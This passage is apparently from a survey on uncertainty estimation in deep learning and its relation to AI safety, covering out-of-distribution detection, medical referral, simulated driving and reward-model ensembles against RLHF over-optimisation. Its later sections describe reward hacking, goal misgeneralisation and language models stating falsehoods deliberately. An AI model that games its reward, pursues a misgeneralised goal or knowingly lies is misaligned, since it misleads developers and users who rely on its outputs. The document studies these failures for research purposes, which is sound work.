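Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a similar case to ask whether a detector should flag such an input at all. If the measurements are medical, a doctor would want to know about an extreme $x_2$. If $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so someone has to decide which differences are relevant.

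Van Amersfoort and colleagues also found an example where the members of an ensemble fail to disagree. They trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points. All the members separated the crescents with nearly the same diagonal line, so the ensemble was certain almost everywhere away from that line, even very far from the points.

Better sampling does not remove these failures, though approximation might explain some of them. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to get close to the exact posterior. Their Bayesian networks beat standard training and deep ensembles on data like the training set, but did surprisingly badly under distribution shift. A later paper from the same group traced the problem largely to input features that are constant in the training data or always vary together.

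This can happen, for example, when a pixel in the corner of a digit image is black in every training example. Black is encoded as zero, so the weight on that pixel never affects a prediction during training, and its posterior is the same as its prior. If a scanner later leaves a bright speck in that corner, every sampled network adds a different random amount to its scores. Ordinary training with weight decay would have pushed the weight to zero, so the speck would have had no effect. The Bayesian average can therefore be thrown off by an irrelevant change, even though it can also be certain about a strange input that matters.

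Malinin and Gales had foreseen part of the difficulty. The posterior gives diverse predictions far from the data only with a suitable prior and approximation, and they thought both were hard to choose for a network with tens of millions of weights.

### Sending uncertain scans to a doctor

A hospital cares less about why a diagnosis is uncertain than about whether a doctor should look at the scan. In 2019, Angelos Filos, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford built a test around that decision, using photographs of the retinas of people with diabetes. A network looks for signs of sight-threatening disease and refers the scans it is least certain about to an expert. The test measures how well the network does on the rest as the number of referrals varies. The researchers concluded that some methods that excel on the small regression data sets used in the early dropout work did worse here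 than simpler baselines.

Neil Band and colleagues extended the test in 2021 with two kinds of distribution shift. In one, the network was trained on American scans and tested on Indian ones. In the other, the training scans left out the most severe cases. The second is a good test of the approach, because severe cases are both unfamiliar to the network and the most dangerous for a hospital to miss.

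Van Amersfoort and colleagues applied the referral idea to ordinary pictures. They mixed familiar and unfamiliar test pictures, counted every prediction on an unfamiliar one as wrong, and measured accuracy after rejecting the most uncertain predictions. On clothes mixed with digits, DUQ did better than an ensemble, even though the ensemble was more accurate on the clothes alone (93.6% against 92.4%). On CIFAR-10 mixed with house numbers, the two did about equally well. That mixture contained about 26,000 house numbers and 10,000 familiar pictures, so even a classifier that got every familiar picture right would score only 28% if it rejected nothing.

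### Stopping a simulated car

Driving adds a problem because each decision affects the next input. Gal co-wrote a 2017 Cambridge paper that argued for Bayesian methods in autonomous vehicles, and later tested them in a simulator with others at Oxford. For *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019), Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues trained a network to choose a steering angle from a single front camera's small greyscale image, using only data from clear weather at noon.

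They explain why an average prediction can be dangerous. If a car could avoid an obstacle by steering left or right, and the network gives both the same probability, the average of the two angles points straight at the obstacle. They therefore measure decision confidence, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior picks an angle close to the chosen one:

$$\eta=P\big(|f^{w}(o)-\pi(o)|\le\epsilon\big)$$

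Here $o$ is the camera image, $\pi(o)$ the chosen angle, $f^{w}(o)$ the angle from a network with sampled weights $w$, and $\epsilon$ the permitted difference. The car slows down and alerts the operator if the confidence is below 0.7, and it brakes and asks the operator to take over if the confidence is below 0.6. It also slows down if the confidence is at least 0.7 but the mutual information is high.

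In the first experiment, the car started 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. In unfamiliar conditions, a controller trained with variational inference always crashed without the warnings. With them, it was safe in 90% of runs, with a margin of 5 percentage points. In the conditions it was trained on, it was safe in every run and never triggered a request for help.

The improvement is large, but the researchers chose the thresholds after watching how the uncertainty changed as the car approached the obstacle. The result shows that uncertainty can signal a danger when developers have already studied how that danger affects it. It is weaker evidence about dangers they have not thought of. The researchers' formula gives $\frac{1}{2\times0.05^2}\ln\frac{2}{0.05}$, or about 740, as the number of runs needed for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and that margin of error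 applies only to the simulated road.

In the second experiment, the car drove through a roundabout in different weather without the warning system. It stayed within the safety boundaries in 91% of runs with variational inference and 77% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Monte Carlo dropout was the only method with a perfect record in the training weather, but its overall figure fell from 87% to 58% when the researchers included rain. They attribute this to its training data and expect that training in all weathers would fix it. The experiment measured only driving, so it doesn't show whether the dropout network was at least uncertain in the rain. All three methods applied the Bayesian treatment only to the last layers, so if the fixed earlier layers had discarded the signs of rain, the network's uncertainty could not have reflected them.

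In 2020 Filos, with Gal, Rowan McAllister and others, used disagreement between models to plan a car's route. They trained several models on expert driving and scored each route with all of them. In the most cautious version, the car takes the route whose lowest score is highest, so a low score from one model can rule a route out. In another version, a human driver decides what to do when the models disagree, and the system learns from that decision.

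### Familiar inputs with new answers

All these detectors respond only to changes in the input, so they miss cases where the input stays the same but the right response changes. For example, a hospital may start treating mild eye disease with a new drug, so that scans the program was right not to refer now need a referral. The scans themselves look the same, so a score computed from the scan alone has the same distribution before and after the change, and its AUROC for telling the two periods apart is exactly 50%. Prior networks, feature density and ensembles all have this limit, however well they detect images of house numbers.

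The same thing happens when the camera cannot record what matters. Black ice can look like a wet road, so the image gives a car that has driven on thousands of wet roads no reason to be uncertain. Large language models have an everyday version of this problem. The question "Who is the prime minister?" is just as ordinary after an election as before it, so nothing in the wording indicates to a model trained before the election that its answer is out of date.

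New labels would eventually reveal the change, but a model that gives old and new data equal weight is slow to learn from them. Suppose the program has seen 10,000 mild cases labelled "no referral" before the change and 100 identical ones labelled "refer" after it. It estimates the chance that such a scan needs a referral at about 1%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Its epistemic uncertainty is tiny, and it treats the new labels as noise. Detecting the change would require giving the program the date of each scan or comparing recent predictions with recent outcomes. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would be just as little use against a system that pursues the wrong goal in surroundings that look familiar.

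## What these researchers meant by safety

In a section on AI safety in the introduction to his thesis, Gal defines the field by the situations in which people use AI. It covers situations where people hand control to an automated system and lives could be at stake, such as medical recommendations, drones, self-driving cars and critical infrastructure. He also includes high-frequency trading, because it can affect whole economies. He does not claim in the thesis that uncertainty estimates would catch a system with the wrong goal.

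Gal calls this interpretation "rather different" from others in the field, which mostly concern reinforcement learning. His example of the usual concern is reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its learning process, and he cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). He instead discusses supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers and could endanger lives by misreading a scan or a road scene. An agent that hacks its reward, by contrast, may predict the results of its actions perfectly, because the mistake lies in what its designers chose to reward.

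### Warnings for doctors, drivers and traders

In Gal's medical example, a program given a scan unlike those it was trained on may make an unreasonable suggestion and bias the specialist. If the program also gave a confidence figure, the specialist would know when a suggestion was only a guess.

For cars, he describes software that recognises objects in camera images and passes them to a set of rules, such as not steering left when there is a cyclist on the left. The rule doesn't protect a cyclist the software fails to detect. If the software could measure its uncertainty about whether an image showed the sky or another vehicle, it could prompt the driver to take over.

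In conventional software, developers can sometimes prove before release that a program works as intended. Gal notes that they can't do this for decisions learned from data. He suggests that operators of critical systems pass uncertain outputs to a person or to a slower, more elaborate model. Neither remedy suits high-frequency trading well, since both take time and the trades depend on speed.

Safety was only one of his reasons for wanting uncertainty estimates. "Beside AI safety", he lists active learning and exploration in reinforcement learning as applications, both of which aim to learn from less data. The thesis abstract emphasises the need for model uncertainty in physics, biology and manufacturing, and does not contain the word "safety".

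### From perception to decision in a self-driving car

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), by McAllister, Gal, Kendall, Cipolla, Adrian Weller and others in Cambridge's engineering department, develops the driving example into a full argument. It divides a car's software into three layers: perception works out what is around the car, prediction estimates what other road users will do, and decision chooses how to move.

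Their illustration is a car approaching an intersection where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception layer detects the other car but misses its flashing indicator. Suppose braking carries a penalty of 5 points and a collision 1,000, and a car turns 90% of the time when its indicator is flashing and 0.1% when it is not. If the perception layer outputs "no indicator", the estimated chance of a turn is 0.1% and the expected penalty for driving on is 1 point, so the car drives on. If it outputs a 30% chance that the indicator is flashing, the estimated chance of a turn is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.001, or about 27%. The expected penalty for driving on is about 271 points, so the car brakes.

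The argument has four premises:

1. The layers form a chain, so an early mistake can cause a crash even if each layer meets its own error limit.
2. A Bayesian network reports high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong.
3. Each layer can pass its uncertainty to the next in a usable form.
4. A decision layer that receives this uncertainty chooses safer actions.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that every layer should use Bayesian deep learning.

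Mistakes spread along such a chain. If three layers each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all three work only about 97% of the time. McAllister and colleagues cite the first death in a car with an assisted driving system, in May 2016. They write that the perception component mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky, and that this mistake carried over into how the car planned its motion. In a 2017 report that they cite, the US road safety regulator found no defect in the car and described braking for a vehicle crossing its path as beyond the system's expected capabilities. If so, a warning from the camera software might have changed nothing, because no later component was designed to act on it.

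The evidence is mixed on whether a Bayesian network reports high uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. At the intersection, a reported 30% chance of a flashing indicator makes the car brake. If the network reports 0.1%, the expected loss from driving on is only 1.9 points, and the car crashes just as the ordinary one would. McAllister and colleagues show a favourable example, in which a network misjudges the distance to the reflective window of a red car and reports high uncertainty in the same place. But they accept that existing approximations can underestimate uncertainty, and that the model itself may rest on wrong assumptions. In the later DNA test, even ensembles were overconfident. McAllister and colleagues do not show what a Bayesian network would have reported about the white trailer. If the trailer's pixels looked enough like sky, the network might have been confident too.

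McAllister and colleagues call passing uncertainty from layer to layer an open problem. The perception network could pass on a set of samples, but they doubt that this is fast enough. If it passes on 50 samples and prediction runs 50 passes on each, one scene takes 2,500 prediction passes. They estimate that a car can usefully predict no more than about 3.3 seconds ahead, the time it takes to cover the 100-metre range of its laser sensor at 30 metres per second. Kendall and Gal's image network alone could take more than twice that long to process one image. McAllister and colleagues also knew of no research on predicting traffic from uncertain inputs. They preferred Bayesian methods to ensembles partly because an ensemble's uncertainties can't necessarily be combined along a chain of layers. Ensembles later did best in Ovadia and colleagues' tests under distribution shift, though those tests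 used stand-alone classifiers rather than chains.

Even with good probabilities, the decision layer needs someone to specify how good each outcome is. McAllister and colleagues point out that a car whose only objective was to avoid collisions would never move. Too much uncertainty has a similar effect, because the possible positions of other road users could cover the whole road within three to ten seconds. McAllister and colleagues want the car to balance safety against the purpose of the journey, and cite Amodei and colleagues on the difficulty of specifying objectives without unintended consequences. Their argument depends on choosing the right objective, the problem Gal had set aside when he defined safety.

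The warnings that prevented most of the simulated crashes at Oxford only partly support the argument, because that car had a single network and no separate layers to pass uncertainty between. McAllister and colleagues also leave open whether developers should work on better uncertainty estimates or simply on better models, since warnings are less necessary when a network reliably recognises white trailers.

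The rest of the paper is about passengers' trust. Under "interpretability", McAllister and colleagues want a car to explain why it suddenly moved left, or to sound an alarm when it is uncertain what to do. Under "compliance", they want it to follow a passenger's wishes, such as slowing down or giving a cyclist more space, within the limits of safety and the law, and to learn these wishes from very few interactions. This part of the paper comes closest to alignment, although they present it mainly as a way to reassure people.

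Weller later worked with Umang Bhatt and others on *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), which treats uncertainty estimates as information that developers owe the people who rely on a model. They see these estimates as a complement to explanations of how the model reached its answer. They are concerned with people's decisions and trust, in loan applications as well as in cars.

### How often uncertainty research mentioned safety

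Kendall made a broader claim in the essay *Deep Learning Is Not Good Enough, We Need Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI*. Kendall begins with the 2016 death and an image classifier's mistake in 2015, and blames such disasters on people's blind trust in models that cannot recognise their own uncertainty. Most of the technical material comes from two papers that Kendall had recently written with others. One studies epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in computer vision. The other uses uncertainty to balance several training objectives in one network, which is much less directly connected with safety. In slides for a talk on the car paper, Kendall limited the conclusion to "safe autonomous vehicles".

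Gal's publicly funded research was also described in terms of safety. University of Oxford's *Yarin Gal announced as Turing AI Fellow* credits the appointment of five new fellows, including Gal, to the joint efforts of the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the Alan Turing Institute and the funding body UK Research and Innovation. His project ran from October 2019 to September 2024. Its public abstract, University of Oxford's *Democratising Safe and Robust AI through Public Challenges in Bayesian Deep Learning*, describes medical uses that "solve problems of AI safety and robustness" by identifying when a system is guessing at random. Gal had used almost the same words about cancer detection in his thesis.

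The fellowship was meant to address a gap in expertise. Practitioners need expert knowledge of AI to build in safe methods, and AI researchers need expert knowledge of fields such as medicine to see where their methods fail. Gal proposed public challenges based on real applications, whose entries would form an open-source toolbox. In this project, a "safe" tool was one that had passed tests of robustness and uncertainty drawn from uses such as medical imaging.

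OATML, Gal's Oxford group, helped to organise the 2021 Bayesian Deep Learning workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with two challenges. One challenge was about approximate inference and the other about "robustness and uncertainty" under real distribution shift, and neither had "safety" in its title.

Gal also made the case for Bayesian deep learning on other grounds. CCIMI's *Bayesian deep learning*, the abstract of a talk at the Cambridge mathematics centre, argues that a link to Bayesian statistics could explain why deep learning methods work, since the field lacks a solid mathematical basis and researchers often justify its methods with metaphors. University of Oxford's *Bayesian Deep Learning*, a short description of the field, lists astrophysics alongside medical diagnosis and autonomous cars. OATML's description of its own research also doesn't use the word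 "safety".

The group does keep a list of publications on safety. OATML's *AI safety and AI for Good* combines two subjects under one label, which makes it a generous measure. A rough sorting of its 39 entries by their abstracts gives the following:

| Subject | Up to 2022 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, calibration or distribution shift | 11 | 2 |
| Misuse of AI systems or attacks on them | 1 | 13 |
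| Extreme risks from advanced AI | 0 | 2 |
| Floods, landslides and satellite images | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 1 |

Until 2022, the group's published safety work was mostly about uncertainty. None of the list's entries from those years is about reward hacking or systems that learn the wrong goal. Of the 11 on uncertainty, four have the word "safety" in their shortened abstracts. Three of these mention "safety-critical" uses such as healthcare and driving, and the fourth seeks guarantees for a car's controller. The word is probably less common in the abstracts of the group's uncertainty papers that are not on the list.

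In the abstract of their 2021 benchmark for detecting eye disease, Band and colleagues at Oxford write that their own field, Bayesian deep learning, had promised greater reliability in safety-critical uses but had fallen short. They blame unrealistic tests. Most of the later entries on the list are about a different danger, people deliberately using or manipulating language models to cause harm.

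### What safety researchers made of the work

Amodei and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of AI systems. They thought practical problems in existing machine learning were a better starting point than speculation about superintelligence. They grouped accidents by cause. The designers may have specified the wrong objective, they may have a good objective that takes too many resources to check often, or the system may have too little data or the wrong data.

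The paper covers five problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and uncertainty has a possible use in each:

| Problem | What the robot might do | How uncertainty might help |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | If the robot is unsure what people value, it may avoid large changes |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Uncertain weights may make a learned reward harder to fool |
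| Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because nobody has time to check | It can ask for feedback where it would learn most |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket | It can avoid actions whose value is very uncertain |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaning products in an office | It can recognise unfamiliar conditions and act cautiously |

Amodei and colleagues cite Gal and Ghahramani's dropout paper under safe exploration, as recent work on uncertainty that could be useful for risk-averse agents. Gal had classed exploration as an application separate from safety. He wanted an agent to learn from fewer trials, while they wanted it to avoid disasters as it learned. They warn that an agent following a consistent exploration plan could do more harm than one acting at random, so a method that makes exploration more efficient doesn't necessarily make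 it safer.

Gal's concern with unfamiliar inputs matches their section on distributional shift almost exactly. They want a system that often performs well on new data and "knows when it is performing badly". One of their examples is a wrong diagnosis made so confidently that nobody checks it. But they do not cite the dropout paper there. They mention Bayesian-style uncertainty only briefly, through a related method that resamples the data to estimate how much a network's weights vary. They say researchers should find out whether this method works on unfamiliar data.

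Amodei and colleagues give more space to statistical methods. One method weights each training example $x$ by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, where $p_0$ is the distribution of inputs in training and $p^*$ the distribution in use. If one road photograph in 1,000 shows fog in training but half do in use, each foggy photograph counts 500 times. In a set of 10,000 photographs, the result then depends heavily on ten of them. The method also assumes that the right answer for a given input never changes. They call this assumption very strong and impossible to test, and say it could lead to silent failures.

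Another method estimates a model's error rate on new data without labels. Suppose three classifiers each choose between two labels, are equally accurate, and make independent mistakes. If every pair agrees on 82% of new inputs, each classifier is right about 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. (They would also agree this often if each were right 10% of the time, but one can usually rule that out.) If the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often and the method overestimates their accuracy.

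Amodei and colleagues also considered what a system should do after it detects something unfamiliar. It could ask a person, but there may be no time, and for a complicated task it may not be clear what to ask. The system could also look for more information, for example by moving closer to a speaker in a noisy room. They thought reinforcement learning researchers had hardly explored this.

Later research agendas still included uncertainty, among them one that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2016. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt put anomaly detection and calibrated confidence under "monitoring", and treat alignment as a separate problem. On this view, uncertainty estimates help people supervise a system, whatever its goals are. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on *Concrete Problems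 in AI Safety*.

### Where the boundary of AI safety lies

Some researchers think all of Gal's subject belongs to AI safety. Balint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh reviewed the literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) and found much work on practical problems with existing systems. They object to tying the field closely to existential risk because doing so could exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, mislead the public, and turn people who doubt such risks against safety measures in general. By their standard, a program that warns a doctor about a doubtful scan clearly counts as AI safety.

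Navaie (2026) gives the field a narrower mission. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, he uses "AI safety" for the broad effort to prevent harm from AI, and "alignment" for the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems compatible with human values. But he says their shared mission is to ensure that catastrophic failures never occur. Ordinary AI research shows what a system can do and reports its average performance, whereas Navaie thinks safety and alignment researchers must show what a system will not do, even in the worst case and even if it hides its faults during testing.

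Much of the Cambridge and Oxford work does poorly by this standard. Calibration error and AUROC are averages, so they can hide rare disasters. Most of the experiments also assume that the network is not trying to mislead anyone. Navaie compares the evidence he wants with that in aviation, where the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, though he does not propose that figure for AI.

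Someone who hears that public money supports "safe and robust AI" might think it pays for research on losing control of advanced systems, when the fellowship abstract is about tools for detecting when a model is guessing. But limiting "safety" to loss of control could make it harder to fund work that prevents ordinary deaths. Gal avoided much of the confusion by stating his definition and saying that others used a different one.

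The definition doesn't show whether his methods would help with alignment. Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In that limit, a system may have no epistemic uncertainty left. A robot with unlimited experience could be certain, correctly, that switching off its vision brings the highest reward. Uncertainty can help only if it is about something that training leaves open, such as what people wanted the reward to measure.

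### Three alignment failures

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers would not endorse. Designers often can't write a formula for the score, so they train a reward model on human judgements and use it to train another model. The reward model can be wrong about unusual behaviour, and its uncertainty might reveal this before the other model learns to exploit the error.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Suppose designers train a delivery robot by rewarding it for reaching the post room, and every post room in training has a red door. The robot may learn to look for red doors. In a building with a blue post room door, it would take the post to the wrong room quickly and without hesitation. The reward was correct throughout training, so checking it for errors would not reveal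 the problem.

A language model can make a false statement because it lacks the knowledge, in which case its answers may vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It can also make one deliberately, when it internally represents the correct answer but its training has favoured a different one. It may then give the same false answer every time, so a measure of how much its answers vary would show little uncertainty.

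## Uncertainty about what people want

A reward model can be as confidently wrong about an unusual answer as the dog-breed classifier was about a cat. If each score came with an error band, developers could discount the scores with wide bands. Several teams have tried this since 2022, with mixed results.

### Training a reward model and optimising against it

Developers start by showing people two answers to the same prompt and recording which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the difference between two scores determines a probability:

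$$P(y_1\text{ preferred to }y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the first answer scores one point more than the second, the model predicts that people will prefer it 73% of the time. A three-point lead raises the prediction to 95%. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns the highest possible probability to the choices people actually made.

Developers can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model itself to write high-scoring answers. They usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training maximises

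$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution of the trained model's answers and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that of the original model's. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the trained model stays to the original.

Both procedures search for high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it, and a longer search is more likely to find a large error. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) show an extreme case in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They trained a language model for a long time against a small reward model, then asked it to name a company that gives back to the community. The answer soon broke down into repetitions of "ensure quality and quality". The small reward model gave this answer a score of 7.1, and a much larger one gave it −0.9.

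In these experiments, a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the set-up in 2023 because paying people to judge every answer is expensive. The gold model labels the training data for a small "proxy" model. The researchers optimise a language model against the proxy and use the gold model to check whether the answers are improving. Gao and his co-authors found that the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises at first and then falls. They called this over-optimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking. Larger proxies and more training data reduced it but did not remove it.

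### Penalising uncertainty

For uncertainty estimates to prevent this, three things have to be true:

1. The reward model's large errors concern answers unlike its training examples.
2. Its uncertainty is high for those answers.
3. Subtracting the uncertainty from the score stops the search from favouring them.

Most researchers have estimated the uncertainty with an ensemble of reward models $R_1,\dots,R_k$, trained separately on the same comparisons. There are two usual rules for combining the scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the ensemble:

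$$R_{\text{low}}=\min_i R_i$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the mean and subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance between the members:

$$R_{\text{var}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i-\lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\Big(R_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_j R_j\Big)^2$$

Suppose that one member of an ensemble of five has a weakness for some kind of gibberish, and that $\lambda$ is 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
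|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 9.0, 0.5, 1.0, 0.8, 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.81 |
| Good answer | 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.96 |

The gibberish has the higher mean because of the single 9.0, but the good answer scores higher under both cautious rules. Taking the lowest score protects against the bad answer as long as at least one member does not overrate it.

### Whether disagreement reveals error

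In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Adam Gleave, an intern at DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving tested the second premise before anyone had tried the cautious rules on language models. They hoped to use active learning to reduce the number of human labels needed. An earlier project had used nearly 100,000 comparisons of summaries, which they estimated at more than four years of full-time work at five minutes each.

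They used a language model with 417 million parameters, pretrained on a large body of text. They built an ensemble by copying this model, giving each copy a new random last layer, and fine-tuning it on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Each copy trained on a different random half of the examples, with each example counted twice. The program could request 4,096 labels out of about 93,000. For each request, it drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one rated most informative by a measure such as the variance between the copies' predictions.

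None of the measures did significantly better than random choice. Gleave and Irving found that the model's stated probabilities were well calibrated, so poor calibration did not explain the failure. Preferences between summaries are noisy, some pairs much more so than others, so choosing pairs by total uncertainty runs into the problem of noisy labels that Houlsby and colleagues had designed BALD to avoid. Measuring disagreement between ensemble members should have solved this problem but did not.

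To find out why, they trained one reward model on the full set of comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew labels from them to train a new ensemble. Because they knew the exact noise in every label, they could compare the ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, so disagreement predicted error better than chance but poorly, explaining about 13% of the variation even with the larger ensemble.

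Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. Pretraining makes it possible to learn a task from few labels, but starting from the same pretrained model may leave the copies little room to differ. Ensembles had earlier succeeded mostly with networks trained from scratch. Gleave and Irving propose pretraining several smaller models, or introducing uncertainty into pretraining itself, for example through dropout. They caution that they studied only summarising, a task in which random choice may be hard to beat.

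### Less over-optimisation at Cambridge and Bristol

Choosing which examples to label requires an ensemble's disagreement to track error fairly closely across ordinary examples. Preventing reward hacking might require only that its members disagree about the strangest answers. Coste, Anwar and David Krueger at Cambridge, with Robert Kirk of University College London, tested this using Gao's set-up in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They optimised a language model with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five proxy reward models, most of them with 44 million parameters each. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to supply the labels and judge the results. Because human raters typically agree only 60–75% of the time, the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped.

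The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones (the abstract gives 70%), compared with the average result for a single reward model. Neither cautious rule showed any over-optimisation, but the plain mean did when a quarter of the labels were flipped.

Over-optimisation was harder to stop in RLHF. Both cautious rules reduced it, but stopping it also took a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which restricted the language model so much that its answers were significantly worse. The variance penalty kept the language model away from answers on which the ensemble members disagreed. With flipped labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value during training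 on the mean, but by only about 20% during training with the variance penalty.

This is good evidence for the third premise, but the test was favourable. The flipped labels were random, so they did not push the ensemble's members in a common direction. Human raters also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring long answers, which random flips do not imitate. Coste and colleagues ask for replications on other data and larger models.

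Yang and colleagues, a team from Bristol, Huawei and University College London, looked for a Bayesian alternative that needs only one reward model. They used Laplace's method, which MacKay had tested on networks thirty years earlier, and applied it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This technique freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains only a small addition to them:

$$h=W_0a+BAa$$

Here $a$ is the input to a layer, and the tables $A$ and $B$ are narrow, so they hold few numbers. After ordinary training, the researchers fit a bell curve around these numbers and use it to calculate a mean score and a variance $\Lambda(x,y)$ for each answer. They then subtract a multiple of either the variance or its square root from the score.

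The experiment copied Coste and colleagues' in most respects, with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The gold score for a single ordinary reward model began to fall when $n$ was large, and the Bayesian penalty made this fall considerably smaller. An ensemble also did much better than a single model, and an ensemble of Bayesian reward models did best. Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends to RLHF, but all the results in their main text are for best-of-$n$ sampling. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats the Bristol paper as part of a growing line of work on using calibrated uncertainty to counter over-optimisation, and builds on it with a reward model that infers a distribution over rewards from a few demonstrations.

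### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google tried to give ensembles the variety that Gleave and Irving had found lacking. They pretrained the language model T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models for every task and size. They built two kinds of ensemble, one from five models with different pretraining seeds and the other from five models that shared a pretraining seed. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and writing summaries that stay consistent with the source. Their preference data came from people, whereas Coste and colleagues had used labels from a gold model.

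The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, which would have given a developer no reason to expect them to disagree often about the best answer. At the largest size, their accuracy on the Reddit comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But on the Reddit and conversation tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

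Varying the pretraining of the ensemble's members helped. In best-of-$n$ sampling on the Reddit task, a larger reward model rated the chosen summary higher than one from the original language model in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model chose, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining chose, and 90% when an ensemble with different pretraining chose. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as the cautious rules, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that using the lowest score was worse overall than the alternatives.

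RLHF still produced reward hacking, most often with single models and least often with ensembles that differed in pretraining. The researchers looked at how the answers had changed and found habits that no ensemble had prevented:

- In the conversation task, about 8% of the answers in the human data contained lists. After training, the figure was about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and training exaggerated this preference.
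- Summaries trained for consistency with the source became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that says little has little to get wrong.

Every ensemble member rewarded these habits. Suppose an ensemble scores a padded answer 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0, and the good answer from the table 2.0, 2.4, 1.6, 2.2 and 1.8. The lowest score is 2.9 for the padded answer and 1.6 for the good one. With $\lambda=0.5$, the mean minus the penalty is 2.998 for the padded answer and 1.96 for the good one. A larger $\lambda$ widens the gap, because the members disagree less about the padded answer (a variance of 0.004) than about the good one (0.08). The rules treat the members' agreement as a sign of accuracy, but here it comes from a bias in the data or the design that all five have learned.

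Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failure to how ensembles extrapolate. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but optimisation moves the language model far from that boundary, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that Monte Carlo dropout may share the flaw because it also doesn't account for an input's distance from the training data. This is plausible, since dropout networks share their weights and so can differ even less than the members of an ensemble.

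They recommend methods that explicitly represent the shift from the training data, and they cite a 2005 paper on learning preferences with Gaussian processes, which Ghahramani co-wrote. The distance-based detectors from Oxford follow a similar idea. Such a detector might well flag a summary twice as long as any in the human data. It is less likely to flag a list, since one in twelve answers in the human data already contained one. The proportion of lists changed, and that can't be detected by scoring each answer separately.

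### Reward models that output a distribution

Work in 2025 and 2026 replaced the single score with a probability distribution over scores. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train one network with two outputs, the mean and the standard deviation of the reward, much as Kendall and Gal gave a vision network a second output for noise. They measure an answer's uncertainty by the average overlap between its distribution and those of other answers.

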